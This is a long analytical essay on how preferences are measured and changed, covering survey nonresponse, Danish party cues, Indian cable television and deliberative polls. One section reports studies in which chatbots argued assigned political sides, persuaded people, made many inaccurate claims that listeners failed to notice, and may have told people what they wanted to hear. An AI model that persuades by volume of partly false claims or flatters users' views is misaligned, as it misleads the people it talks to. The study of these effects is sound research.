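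That is reassuring only if the 55 missing people were like the others with similar injuries. The share satisfied would be 42% if none of them were satisfied and 88% if all of them were. The true share is probably far from both limits, but the range can't be narrowed without an assumption about the missing people. Anyone who quotes the 78% should at least say how many people it leaves out.

It is better to ask people early and keep asking, so that those who die have already given an answer. The mortality study's researchers did this in 1985, so they could tell that dissatisfied people were more likely to die. But the earliest answers are the least informed, and the question may be distressing. Dixon and colleagues didn't ask about life satisfaction at six months, because people with spinal injuries had advised them that it was too sensitive so soon.

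Some people whom surveys leave out can answer if researchers make the effort. Kuzma-Kozakiewicz and colleagues spent three to four hours with each patient, and 12 of the 19 spelled out answers by looking at letters on a screen that tracked their eyes. Only one of them had such a device for everyday use. *Is it feasible to assess self-reported quality of life* describes a simple sign-language questionnaire for deaf people with mild to moderate intellectual disability. Their answers agreed fairly well with another measure of their well-being, while the ratings of three kinds of proxy did not. That measure also came from the respondents, which gives their answers a slight advantage in the comparison, but the result is a good reason to try asking people before turning to a proxy.

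Weighting can't help when nobody in a group can answer, because there are no responses to weight. People with profound intellectual disabilities can't confirm or correct what others say about them. *Characterisation of Quality of Life and Its Utility as a Descriptor* concludes that there is therefore no basis for calling one group of proxies more accurate than another. Proxies underrate the quality of life of people with milder disabilities, but adding a couple of points to their ratings might not correct them for people with profound disabilities, where the error could be smaller or in the opposite direction. The same review found that proxies said most about what they could easily observe and least about what was most subjective. Carers can still notice pain, fear and enjoyment, which are evidence of welfare even when there is no stated preference.

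Young children are in a similar position. A baby has no view on whether a risky operation is worth it. She may tell her parents thirty years later that they chose well, but even this evidence comes only from children who survived.

Future people have no preferences yet, and today's decisions will affect who they are and what they come to want. Asking living people to answer for them helps little. In *Survey Results* (2016), the blog Slate Star Codex surveyed 1,090 self-selected readers and found almost no correlation between whether they would personally prefer a hard life to a painless death and whether they thought it good to create new people. A government can still be confident that people born in 2100 will need clean water and will suffer if they are ill, because it knows what water and illness do to people. Surveying living people would not make it more certain of this.

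## Wishes changed by party leaders in Denmark and by television in India

Living people's preferences can also change within weeks, sometimes because a politician has set out to change them. In early 2010, Danes who lost their jobs could draw unemployment benefit for up to four years. Ministers from the governing Liberal and Conservative parties had repeatedly denied that they planned to cut it, but on 25 May 2010 they announced a deal with the Danish People's Party that halved the period to two years. In his New Year's speech on 1 January 2011, the Liberal prime minister, Lars Løkke Rasmussen, proposed abolishing a popular early retirement scheme, which ministers had also said they had no plans to change. Both times, many of the governing parties' voters adopted their party's new position.

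### Before and after the announcements

A party cue is a signal of which party or leader supports a policy. Researchers usually study party cues in experiments, because real parties seldom reverse their position on a major issue, and once one has, it is too late to ask its voters what they thought before. Rune Slothuus, a political scientist at Aarhus University, expected that Danish parties would have to find savings after the financial crisis of 2008. He and his colleagues guessed which cuts the parties might propose and asked a panel of Danes about them in advance. The parties later proposed two of those cuts.

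Slothuus and Bisgaard, in *How Political Parties Shape Public Opinion in the Real World* (2021), analysed five rounds of this survey. One round ended six weeks before the unemployment deal, and the next began two weeks after it. On a scale from 0 to 1, support for the cut among voters of the Liberal Party and the Danish People's Party rose from 0.57 to 0.71, according to Aarhus BSS's *When parties change their position, voters follow*. Support for abolishing early retirement rose from 0.69 to 0.87 after the speech. (Before rounding, the increases were 15 and 17 points.)

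Slothuus and Bisgaard compared these voters with similar people whose parties had not changed position. Both groups were living through the same economic crisis, so if bad news about the deficit had been enough to change people's minds, the comparison group should have changed theirs too. Some people went from opposing welfare cuts to supporting them, so the change was not just lukewarm supporters becoming keener.

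Slothuus, Petersen and Rathlev, in *Politiske partier som opinionsledere* (2012), an earlier report on the same panel, give the share of each party's voters who agreed with the cuts:

| Voters of | Shorter benefit, April 2010 | Shorter benefit, June 2010 | Less early retirement, June 2010 | Less early retirement, January 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberals and Conservatives | 57% | 74% | 67% | 84% |
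| Danish People's Party | 38% | 53% | 45% | 51% |
| Social Liberals | 40% | 52% | 88% | 83% |
| Social Democrats and parties to their left | 14% | 15% | 34% | 29% |

Among the governing parties' voters, support for shortening the benefit rose from 57% in April to 74% in June. That rise is equivalent to two in five of those who had not agreed in April changing their minds. The higher support lasted, and was again 74% in November 2011.

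The questions didn't match the reforms exactly. The researchers had asked about a cut from four years to two and a half, because nobody knew yet what the government would propose. The early retirement figures average the answers to two statements, one that the age limit should rise soon and one that the scheme would eventually have to be abolished.

The changes also only partly match which party reversed its position. They match well on early retirement, where Liberal voters moved by 21 points and Conservative voters, whose party had long wanted to change the scheme, moved by only 11. But on unemployment benefit, Conservative voters moved nearly as much as Liberal voters (14 points against 18), although their party had also spoken in favour of that cut before. The increase among Social Liberal voters, whose party had always wanted a shorter period, could be due to chance. Perhaps voters respond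 when their party starts campaigning for something, whether or not the party used to oppose it.

People who stay in a panel for a year and a half probably follow politics more closely than most, so they are more likely to hear about their party's position. A telephone survey that Slothuus and colleagues ran at the same time suggested that this did not distort the results much.

It may also be easier to lead right-wing voters towards welfare cuts than away from them, especially in a crisis. But in 2005, when there was no crisis, the new leader of the Social Democrats proposed trimming early retirement, and that party's voters shifted by about as much. Nemčok et al., whose research builds on the Danish study, suggest that such shifts may explain why researchers have struggled to show that parties lose votes by cutting welfare, since voters who come to agree with a cut have no reason to punish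 anyone for it.

### What a single news story does

Most people learn their party's position from the news. Skytte (2025), in *The effect of real-news party cues*, prepared versions of 70 real articles about political proposals with and without the party cues. In experiments with 12,177 Americans, the cues had mostly modest effects on readers' opinions of the proposals.

Skytte measured the effect of a much weaker signal, which may explain why this finding and the Danish result seem to conflict. One mention of a party in one article is weak compared with weeks of intense coverage of a prime minister's change of heart. The articles also contained a good deal of information about the policies, and their party cues were often subtle or ambiguous. Some readers of the version without cues could presumably guess which party was behind a proposal anyway, so the two versions were nearly the same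 for them.

Slothuus also chose his topics in the hope of catching a dramatic reversal, so the Danish figures show how much parties can shift their voters' opinions in unusual cases. The figures include the effect of the government's arguments for its plans. Løkke Rasmussen's voters heard both that he wanted to abolish early retirement and why, and the panel can't separate the two effects. Slothuus thinks the shift came mainly from parties informing their voters rather than from blind loyalty. But voters on the left could hear the same arguments, and their support for cutting early retirement fell from 34% to 24% in the year to June 2011. The arguments evidently worked best on people who already trusted the person making them.

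### Trusting a party and having an opinion

Following a party can be as sensible as taking a mechanic's advice on tyres. A driver who takes that advice may know nothing about tyres but still want a safe car. Similarly, someone who wants lower public spending but has no time to study the benefit system may reasonably infer that a cut is worth making if a party with the same aim supports it.

In the tax experiments described by LSE (2019), Democrats would support either a sales tax or an income tax, depending on which one their party backed. They became less willing to follow their party once the researchers told them that sales taxes are regressive, meaning that they take a larger share of income from the poor. These people had no real preference between the taxes when they first answered, since their party could lead them to choose either one. But they apparently did care about how a tax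 affects the poor, and only needed to learn which tax would hurt the poor.

Tappin and Mckay (2026), in *Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information*, tested more generally what makes people rely less on their party. In two large experiments with American adults, facts about a policy weakened the influence of party cues, but getting people to think harder did not. One would expect this if people use cues to fill gaps in their knowledge, because thinking harder about a tax does not reveal who pays it. NOMIS Foundation's *Policy over party* (2026) adds that some people may treat the facts only as new hints about what their side favours. A Democrat who hears the word "regressive" might conclude that Democrats are supposed to be against the tax, and a change in her answer would look the same whether she was following her party or judging the tax by its effects.

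It is harder to believe that Danes had no opinion on early retirement, which was popular and well established. People elsewhere also seem to resist cues more when they have a firm view. *Does issue importance attenuate partisan cuetaking* reports that cues moved people less on issues they already considered important, particularly if the cue went against their party's usual position. A large shift therefore suggests that many people's earlier opinion was weak, but not that they had none. Someone can mildly favour a benefit and still trust her party's judgement over her own on whether the country can afford it.

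Even when following a party is sensible for each voter, it makes polls less informative. Suppose that 1,001 voters have the same aims, and that each of them, judging alone, has a 55% chance of picking the policy that serves those aims better. If their mistakes are independent, the majority will pick the better policy about 99.9% of the time. If their party has a 70% chance of being right, each voter does better by following it, but when they all do, the poll reflects only the party's judgement and the majority is right only 70% of the time. Real voters share many of their mistakes, so a real majority that judged without following a party would do much worse than 99.9%. Still, the jump from 57% to 74% does not show that all the extra supporters had studied the reform and approved of it.

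The Danish answers are also only partly about the respondents' own welfare. Most people who supported a shorter benefit period were presumably not living on the benefit. Like the people who offered money for penguins, they were judging what ought to happen, here to the unemployed and the public finances. Slothuus and Bisgaard's *Party over pocketbook* looked at Danes who did have a personal stake in a policy. Party cues moved them at least as much as in earlier research, but did not lead them to go against their self-interest. If this also held in 2010, some of the people with most to lose from the reform would have remained opposed to it, but a poll of all the party's voters would not have distinguished them from people with nothing at stake.

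### Cable television in 21 villages

In India, television seems to have changed opinions on a much more basic matter. *The Power of TV* (Jensen and Oster, 2009) uses a survey of 2,700 households in 180 mostly rural communities, repeated every year for three years from 2001. Cable television was already available in 91 of the communities, arrived in 21 in the second or third year, and did not reach the other 68 during the survey. The paper compares the change in women's answers after cable arrived with the change over the same period elsewhere.

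Interviewers asked women whether a husband may beat his wife in each of six situations, such as when she neglects the children or cooks badly. After cable arrived, women accepted beating in fewer situations, and fewer of them wanted their next child to be a boy. They also reported more say over matters such as household purchases and going to the market. Some of these differences were as large as those associated with about five more years of education.

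*All You Need is Cable TV?* (Iversen and Palmer-Jones, 2018) reanalysed the data and reproduced most of the results. But the effect on attitudes to beating is smaller than the comparison with education suggests. On average, women accepted beating in 0.16 fewer of the six situations, which is about 16 fewer yeses among the 600 answers that 100 women would give. Three of the six answers did not change significantly, including whether a husband may beat a wife he suspects of being unfaithful. The share of women who rejected beating in every situation did not change.

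Iversen and Palmer-Jones also found that Jensen and Oster had misdescribed one of the questions. Jensen and Oster said it asked whether a man may beat his wife if her family fails to give the expected jewellery. The interviewers had actually asked about a wife who misuses the household's money or spends it on herself. They had changed the question because of an alleged dowry murder in the news in Tamil Nadu. Without this question, the effect falls from 0.16 to 0.11 and is only marginally significant.

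That doesn't settle the matter, because asking survey respondents whether a man may beat his wife over money is still reasonable, even if Jensen and Oster described the question wrongly. Counting only women who reject all beating is also a crude measure, since a woman who used to accept it in five situations and now accepts it in one would count as unchanged.

A more serious problem is that cable had almost no effect on women with no education, who made up 54% of the sample. The number of situations in which women found beating acceptable fell by 0.32 among those with some education, but by only about 0.06 among those with none. Differences in viewing can explain only part of this gap, because more than half of the uneducated women in places with cable watched television at least once a week.

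The whole result also depends on 21 places. A study with so few will usually miss a small effect, and any effect it does find is more likely to be a fluke. Something else, such as a new road, might have arrived in the same year as cable. Iversen and Palmer-Jones are suspicious of how quickly attitudes changed, since some women gave different answers within a year, and an earlier Indian soap opera about women's equality, *Hum Log*, had not made its viewers more aware of women's issues. Women may also have learned from television which answers sound modern, without changing what they thought.

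The study therefore gives some reason to think that cable changed the attitudes of women with some schooling, but little reason to think it changed those of other women. It doesn't show whether husbands became less violent, because the questions were about what women found acceptable.

### Where the old wish came from

Two imaginary people who changed as these studies describe can help show what makes an influence acceptable. Jens votes Liberal. In April 2010 he wanted to keep unemployment benefit at four years, but by June he wanted it cut to two. Lata, who went to school for six years, lives in a village that got cable in 2002. She used to think that a man may beat his wife for cooking badly, and now she doesn't.

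Other people caused Lata's and Jens's old opinions as well as their new ones, so outside influence is no reason to favour the old ones. Lata presumably learned what husbands may do from the people who brought her up, and Jens may have supported the four-year period partly because Liberal ministers defended it until May. A rule that excluded every preference with an outside cause would leave hardly any.

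The cause of an opinion matters more if it would have produced the same opinion whatever the facts were. In the tax experiments, the Democrats' first answers were almost no evidence about the taxes, because their party could have talked them into either. If Jens would adopt any position Løkke Rasmussen took, his answers in April and June are both poor evidence about the benefit. The same is true of Lata's answers if she would have accepted whatever her elders taught her and, later, whatever she saw on television. As with adaptive preferences, this is a reason to give the answers less weight, but not a reason to believe the opposite.

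### Whether what they learned was true

Jens may have changed his mind because ministers told him that the country could no longer afford the four-year period. Someone could check that claim against the government's accounts. If it was true, his June opinion is better informed than his April one, and it makes no difference that he heard it from a politician. If it was false, he is in the same position as the man who asked for antibiotics. In the Aarhus BSS article, Slothuus gives a clear example of the second case: Donald Trump persuaded many Republicans, without evidence, that the result of the 2020 election was misleading.

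Television drama is harder to check because it makes few definite claims, and the Indian survey didn't record what women watched. Lata may have learned that many women elsewhere go to the market without asking permission, which bears on whether wives everywhere have to obey their husbands. She may also have picked up a false idea of how rich city people are, but that has no bearing on whether wives have to obey.

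Lata's old answer was a judgement about what husbands may do. It didn't mean that she liked being hit, or that it would have done her no harm. Beatings cause pain, injury and fear whether or not the victim thinks her husband is entitled to them, and one can know this without asking her. That is the main reason to think her new opinion serves her better, and it doesn't depend on proving that beating is wrong, which no fact about other people's marriages can do. The reason would be just as good if she had got the opinion from her grandmother, and the opposite opinion would be no better for having come from television.

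### More to choose from

Another possibility is to trust influences that give people more options and distrust those that take options away. Television seems to do well by this standard, because Lata has now seen ways of living that she might never have come across in her village. But she may know about an option without having it. If she can't leave a violent husband because she has no money and nowhere to go, seeing a life she can't have may, for a while, only make her unhappy.

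The Danish reforms took options away. A bricklayer with bad knees who had planned to retire early would have to find another way to stop working. That is an objection to the reform, not to how people came to support it. A person can have good reasons to want fewer options for himself or others. He may think, for example, that the money would do more good in hospitals. The process that changed Jens's mind may even have widened his view, by leading him to consider a cut that no leading Liberal had defended before. The test therefore has to judge how a person came to want something separately from what he wants. If he heard the case for both sides and could easily have found out more, the influence left him free to disagree, however restrictive the policy was.

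### Knowing where an opinion came from

Ben Colburn's test for adaptive preferences is whether a preference depends on an influence that has to stay hidden. The test also works here, and researchers have run two kinds of experiment that approximate it.

Ferrari (2026), in *Does Informing Partisans About Partisan Bias Reduce Partisan Bias?*, warned some participants that parties sometimes support policies that their own voters would reject if they considered them more carefully. According to University at Buffalo's *Can Awareness Disrupt Partisan Bias In Policy Evaluation?*, 798 participants gave their opinions on eight policies. The warning reduced the effect of being told that Republicans in Congress supported a policy by 13.8 percentage points among Republicans and by 6 points among Democrats, though the reduction among Democrats was only marginally significant. When the parties' positions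 were reversed, the warning made no significant difference. So some people partly withdraw an opinion when they realise how they may have formed it, while others are content to keep agreeing with their party.

Robison (2021), in *Partisan Influence in Suspicious Times*, gave people a reason to distrust their party. For example, participants read that it had adopted a tax policy after companies that stood to benefit made large contributions to its legislators. On average, they were then less willing to follow the party. They were generally more willing when told that the party had consulted experts and the public. People seemed to accept the party's influence as such but cared who had influenced the party first.

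The people who read about the lobbying still thought that their party had the better arguments and that the policy would turn out well. They were apparently refusing to reward bad behaviour, which is a respectable reason for opposing a policy. So someone can reject the source of an opinion without changing their mind about whether the policy would be good for them.

Jens would probably pass the test. The prime minister's position was public, and Jens can say that he trusts the Liberals to look after the economy. He would fail if he learned that lobbyists had written the proposal and he then rejected it. Lata can happily admit that she got her new opinion from a television serial, but in 2001 she might have been just as happy to say that she got her old one from her mother. Each opinion passes when she judges it by the values she held at the time, just as Paul, the artist who might become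 a banker, would approve of whichever life he ended up with.

Passing the test therefore shows that a person hasn't been tricked in a way she would object to, but it doesn't show which of two opinions, sincerely held at different times, to follow. In Lata's case, the harm that beatings do settles the matter. Jens's case is harder, because whether two years of benefit is better than four depends on how quickly people find work, what else the money would pay for and what the country owes to people who can't find a job.

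A ministry could still learn more from a voter than a poll taken the week after a speech would show. It could explain each policy's probable effects before telling him which parties support it, and ask him again some months later. It could also ask unemployed people separately, since they know what the last two years of the benefit are worth to them.

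## Opinions changed by chatbots and by organised deliberation

A party leader gives everyone the same speech, but a chatbot can argue with millions of people separately and answer each person's objections. To measure how well this works, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults discuss politics with one of 19 language models. (*Science* published the results in December 2025.)

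Each participant rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked to a model by text, and rated the statement again. The experiments covered 707 issues, and the researchers told the model which side to argue. Participants could stop after two exchanges and still be paid, but the average conversation lasted seven exchanges and nine minutes.

In the average condition, participants ended up 9.4 points closer to the model's side than a control group that had no such conversation. Among people who had disagreed at the start, the difference was 15.2 points. A conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message it had written. A month later, 36% to 42% of the conversation's effect remained.

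### More claims and more mistakes

In these experiments, giving the model personal information about each user so it could tailor its arguments added less than half a point on average, although many people worry about this kind of persuasion. A tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model added more, about 1.6 points. Two versions of GPT-4o differed by 3.5 points despite being the same size, apparently because OpenAI had changed the later stages of training.

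The researchers also trained a second model to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would be most persuasive, and sent the reply it chose at each turn. This raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, about the same as the older version of GPT-4o.

Of the eight persuasion strategies tested, telling the model to concentrate on facts and evidence worked best. It shifted opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive. Telling stories or appealing to the listener's moral values had less effect.

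An automated fact-checker, whose ratings agreed well with those of professionals, rated 81% of the models' claims as more accurate than inaccurate. But when the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, only 62% of its claims were rated accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

The most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would shift opinions by an estimated 15.9 points. In conversations of this kind, models made about 22 checkable claims, of which 29.7% were inaccurate, compared with averages of 5.6 claims and 16.0% across all conditions. A participant therefore heard roughly 16 accurate claims and six or seven inaccurate ones, compared with about five accurate claims and one inaccurate one in an average conversation.

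This doesn't mean that falsehoods persuade better than truths. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. *How do AI models persuade?*, from the UK AI Security Institute, which took part in the research, suggests that a model making many claims may run out of reliable facts.

More facts don't always make a chatbot more persuasive. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, gave newer models the same instruction in experiments with Americans. They found no overall benefit, and the instruction made GPT-4.1 considerably less persuasive.

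### Chatbots against champion debaters

Chen and colleagues also compared chatbots with a campaign video of 30 to 60 seconds. The video raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower, in-state rate of college tuition by 13.5 percentage points, and the chatbots raised it by 20.3. But a chatbot typically wrote about 600 words, so some of its advantage may come from having more time to present arguments.

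Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI and human persuaders more closely in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. Both argued by text for the same ten British policies, and the researchers didn't tell the listeners which they were talking to. The human persuaders included 19 professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the policies, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for a top prize of £1,000. Many later tried again after two four-hour sessions with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place.

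| Human persuaders | Shift in listeners' opinions | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people recruited online | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

The AI seems to have won mainly by saying more. A debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and tied with the coached debaters. The result might therefore be different in a spoken debate.

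Listeners were bad at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with listeners' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims made people feel they had learned a lot, just as accurate ones did. This is a problem for identifying informed preferences by asking people whether they feel well informed.

Most of the effect wore off within five to ten months. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the listeners again, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which they couldn't distinguish from zero. But these people had talked to a persuader once or a few times, while many people use chatbots every week. Nobody knows yet whether the effects of repeated conversations would accumulate.

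### A weekend in Dallas

Someone who has heard 37 claims for one side of an argument may know more than before and still be badly informed. In the 1980s, the political scientist James Fishkin developed the deliberative poll to find out what people would think if they had time to consider both sides. Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021), in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, describe one called America in One Room, which took place in Dallas in September 2019:

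1. A research organisation recruited a random sample of 526 registered voters, who rated 47 policy proposals from 0 to 10 before seeing any material.
2. The voters received a briefing with the strongest arguments for and against each proposal. Experts with opposing views and an advisory committee had checked it for balance.
3. The organisers assigned them at random to groups of about 13, whose moderators were trained not to hint at their own opinions.
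4. Each group agreed on questions for panels of experts who disagreed with one another.
5. At the end of the weekend, the voters rated the proposals again in a confidential questionnaire.

A control group of 844 people filled in both questionnaires but didn't attend, and their views hardly changed. In Dallas, the share of Republicans who wanted the country to accept fewer refugees fell from 65% to 34%. Republican support for protecting people brought into the country illegally as children rose from 36% to 61%. Some opinions moved to the right instead, with Democrats' support for the most ambitious plans to redistribute money falling by as much as 40 percentage points.

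In *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024) examined whether the changes lasted. They combined the answers on the 26 most partisan proposals into scores from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative). The average score on immigration fell from 4.34 to 3.17 over the weekend, but had risen back to 4.01 ten months later. On the economy it rose from 4.26 to 4.79, then fell back to 4.34. Compared with the control group, the changes in policy views appear not to have lasted.

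Changes have lasted better on some other questions. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *America in One Room* reports that in a later poll about elections, support for letting people with felony convictions vote after leaving prison rose from 50% to 65%, and was still 58% three months later. However, the lab's summary concentrates on proposals where the change lasted, and three months is much shorter than ten.

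### Better informed, or just influenced?

The case for trusting these results is that most people otherwise have little reason to study politics. One vote in millions almost never decides the outcome, so a busy person has good reason not to read up on refugee policy. A deliberative poll gives that person a reason to pay attention and presents both sides' arguments together. Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues claim in *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy* that the results represent what the whole public would think under similarly good conditions.

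Fishkin and his co-authors don't think that the later reversal undermines this. In their view, people forget arguments and go back to their usual friends and news, but the judgement they made while the arguments were fresh can still serve as a recommendation. That seems right, since someone who reads a contract carefully, signs it and forgets the details a year later still made an informed choice. But the reversal could also mean that people had changed their answers more because of the company they were in that weekend than because of the arguments they heard.

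It also matters who took part. The philosopher Cristina Lafont objects that citizens who didn't may disagree with the result and not feel represented by it. A sample of registered voters also can't include illegal immigrants, though several of the proposals would affect them more than any of the participants in Dallas. On those proposals, the voters were judging what should happen to other people, so even a perfectly informed answer would be weak evidence of those people's welfare.

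People who are willing to spend a weekend discussing politics with strangers may also be unusual. Fishkin and colleagues found that the participants and the control group began with similar attitudes towards people who disagreed with them, and similar scores on five of seven questions about political knowledge. Yet a year later, the participants preferred Joe Biden to Donald Trump by 28 points, and the control group by only 4. The researchers think deliberation made people more engaged in politics. But the participants' policy views had mostly returned to where they started, so one weekend is unlikely to explain the whole difference. The two groups may have differed in some way that nobody measured.

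The briefing is another possible source of bias. A committee can remove slanted wording, but somebody still has to decide which arguments are strongest and which proposals to include. In Dallas, the proposals were ones that presidential candidates or other policy-makers were already discussing, so voters who wanted something else would not have found it in the materials.

Group pressure is harder to assess. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that discussion often makes groups more extreme, because members want to fit in and mostly hear arguments for the side they already favour. The Dallas poll had protections against this, including mixed groups, balanced materials and no show of hands. The two parties' average positions moved closer together on 20 of the 26 most partisan proposals, which Sunstein's theory would not predict for like-minded groups.

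However, a confidential questionnaire only removes the pressure to give a particular answer in front of others, and doesn't undo the effect of spending three days with a dozen people one has come to like. Fishkin and colleagues report that in experiments, people who received only the information changed their opinions little or not at all. They take this as a reason to bring people together, since discussion may get them to think about the information. But one would also expect this result if people were influencing each other in ways that had little to do with the facts.

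Studies of what people say in these discussions could help decide between the two explanations. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) cites one in which statements backed by reasons changed more opinions, and another, with 65 participants, in which personal experiences had a significant effect. An experience can be a good reason, such as when a nurse explains what happens to patients without insurance. But one moving story can also persuade people more than better evidence about thousands of people.

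### Using one to judge the other

If deliberation usually improves people's opinions, it could help distinguish chatbots that inform people from those that merely persuade them. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) propose comparing how opinions shift after a conversation with a language model with how they shift after a deliberative poll on the same proposals. They consider similar shifts a sign, though not proof, that the model's influence is good.

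The researchers took 65 proposals from four American polls on subjects such as taxes, climate policy, elections and the behaviour of chatbots. Each of 4,088 Americans rated the proposals on one topic, then talked to one of six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Three-quarters discussed that topic, and the rest, a control group, talked about travel. Everyone then rated the proposals again. The researchers didn't tell the models to persuade anyone, and they encouraged participants to treat the models as discussion partners.

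About 44% of those who discussed policy said the conversation had changed their views. Proposals that had gained more support in the polls also tended to gain more in the conversations, and this relationship is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.02 for the questions on American politics and p = 0.01 for those on chatbots). People who had talked about travel showed no sign of it. The six models had very similar effects.

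Deliberation in the polls reduced the average gap between Democrats and Republicans by 0.31 points on a ten-point scale, but talking to a model left it almost unchanged. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that models may be more likely than political opponents to tell people what they want to hear, though they didn't test this.

The comparison assumes that the polls moved people in a good direction. Hewitt and colleagues defend this assumption by appealing to the polls' procedure, since people who disagree about refugees might still agree that a balanced discussion is a fair way to form a view about them. But the models' conversations didn't follow that procedure. Nobody vetted the models' arguments for balance, and the participants met no one who disagreed with them. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that very different processes can produce similar results.

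The similarity could even come from a shared mistake. If the experts who check briefings and the writers whose text the models learned from overlook the same thing, deliberation and chatbots will mislead people in the same direction. The models may also have learned from published reports of the polls.

A correlation can also hide a bias. Suppose that average support for three proposals changed by +1, 0 and −1 points in a poll, and by +3, +2 and +1 after talking to a model. The correlation is perfect, but the model increased support for everything, including the proposal that people liked less after deliberating. Anyone using the benchmark therefore needs to look at each proposal separately. Hewitt and colleagues recommend this for large differences, especially those that would benefit the company that made the model. Agreement can also deserve suspicion, since the poll about chatbots was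 Meta's Community Forum and Meta makes one of the six models.

The polls may sometimes be wrong. A model might mention an important fact that the briefing left out, and so move people in the opposite direction for a good reason. Hewitt and colleagues accept this and advise against training models to match the polls. Used this cautiously, the benchmark is helpful mainly when the model and the poll give different results, because someone can then read the conversations and the briefing to check which misled people.

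### What the second answer measures

A survey taken after people talk with a chatbot instructed to persuade them mostly measures how well the chatbot argued for its assigned side. In Chen and colleagues' second experiment, models argued against whatever view each participant already held, and they were persuasive on both sides. Like the Democrats whose party could persuade them to support either tax, many of these participants could have ended up with the opposite opinion. Their answers are therefore poor evidence about which policy is better, even if they learned some true facts from the conversation.

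The fact that a new opinion lasts is little evidence that it is better than the old one. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) had 124 people discuss 20 moral dilemmas with a chatbot. One version argued that some acts are wrong whatever good they do, and the other that the right act is the one with the best overall results. Each group moved towards its chatbot's theory, and much of the change remained two weeks later. The researchers conclude that people had taken in the arguments. They may be right, although people answered the same 20 dilemmas each time and could have remembered their earlier answers. But the two groups moved towards rival theories, so a view's lasting can't show that it was the better one.

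A changed answer does not always lead to changed behaviour. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) measured both attitudes and actions such as signing a petition. Hackenburg and colleagues cite it as showing that a chatbot's effects on the two can be unrelated. Their own research found effects on both, but in separate experiments. In the experiment that used real money, the AI increased donations to Save the Children by about 21p out of a £1 bonus, compared with 7p for professional canvassers. Neither increase was detectable four and a half months later.

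The answers at the end of a deliberative poll are better evidence of an informed preference, because the organisers try to present both sides and don't choose which one should win. Still, the answers show what people thought after reading one briefing in one group. Organisers could test how much the briefing matters by giving a second sample one written by a different team. If opinions in both samples moved in the same direction, the choice of authors would be a less likely explanation for the change.

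They could also find out why opinions drift back. Some of the Republicans who changed their minds in Dallas about refugees presumably wanted fewer refugees again by the following summer. The organisers could have sent these people the briefing again and repeated the question. Those it persuaded a second time would probably just have forgotten the arguments. If it didn't persuade most of them, the arguments alone probably hadn't changed their minds in Dallas, unless later events had made the arguments less convincing.

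## Aid recipients asked to weigh lives against income

Unlike the voters in Dallas, who could vote on the policies they had discussed, people who receive foreign aid usually have no say in how donors spend it. GiveWell, a charity evaluator that directed $397 million to global health and development programmes in 2024, has twice paid researchers to ask people similar to aid recipients what they value most.

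GiveWell's *Apples, Oranges, and Outcomes* uses an example to show why GiveWell wants to know how aid recipients weigh lives against income. GiveWell very roughly estimates that $10,000 could double the consumption of about 15 very poor people for a year, correct clubfoot in eight children, or prevent two children from dying of malaria. Choosing among these requires a judgement about how the outcomes compare. GiveWell expresses its judgement in numbers it calls moral weights. Doubling one person's consumption for a year has a weight of 1, so if preventing a death has a weight of 100, it does as much good as doubling the consumption of 100 people for a year.

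For several years, GiveWell's own staff supplied the weights. In August 2019 these were 48 for a child under five and 85 for anyone older. The staff had thought hard about the question, but GiveWell (2020) admits that they had limited insight into the lives of the people concerned, and that the weights could change sharply when employees joined or left. Researchers had rarely asked people in sub-Saharan Africa such questions. GiveWell therefore commissioned IDinsight, a research organisation, to survey people who resembled the recipients of its grants.

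### The price of a small risk

IDinsight spent 2018 testing more than ten methods in Kenya. GiveWell's *IDinsight — Beneficiary Preferences Survey (2019)* reports that the answers depended heavily on how interviewers framed the questions. In one pilot, most people rejected a question about how much money they would accept to take on a risk (IDinsight 2018), so the researchers asked how much people would pay to avoid one.

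Redfern, Li and colleagues (2024) report in *Lessons from Applying Value of Statistical Life and Alternate Methods* that they interviewed 1,820 people from poor households in Ghana and Kenya in 2019. Average consumption was about $300 per person per year, and 56% could not read and write.

The first method estimates the value of a statistical life, the total that people would pay for small reductions in risk that together prevent one death. Interviewers described a disease that gave each person a 20 in 1,000 chance of dying over the next ten years, and a medicine that would lower the chance to 15 in 1,000. They asked respondents what they would pay for the medicine, for themselves or for their child. Respondents could spread the payments over the ten years, so that a lack of cash would limit their answers less.

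The average offer for a child under five was $204. If 1,000 parents each paid that much, five fewer children would die:

1,000 × $204 ÷ 5 deaths = $40,800 per death averted

IDinsight then divided this by $286, which is roughly what a very poor person consumes in a year, and so what it would cost to double that person's consumption for a year:

$40,800 ÷ $286 ≈ 143

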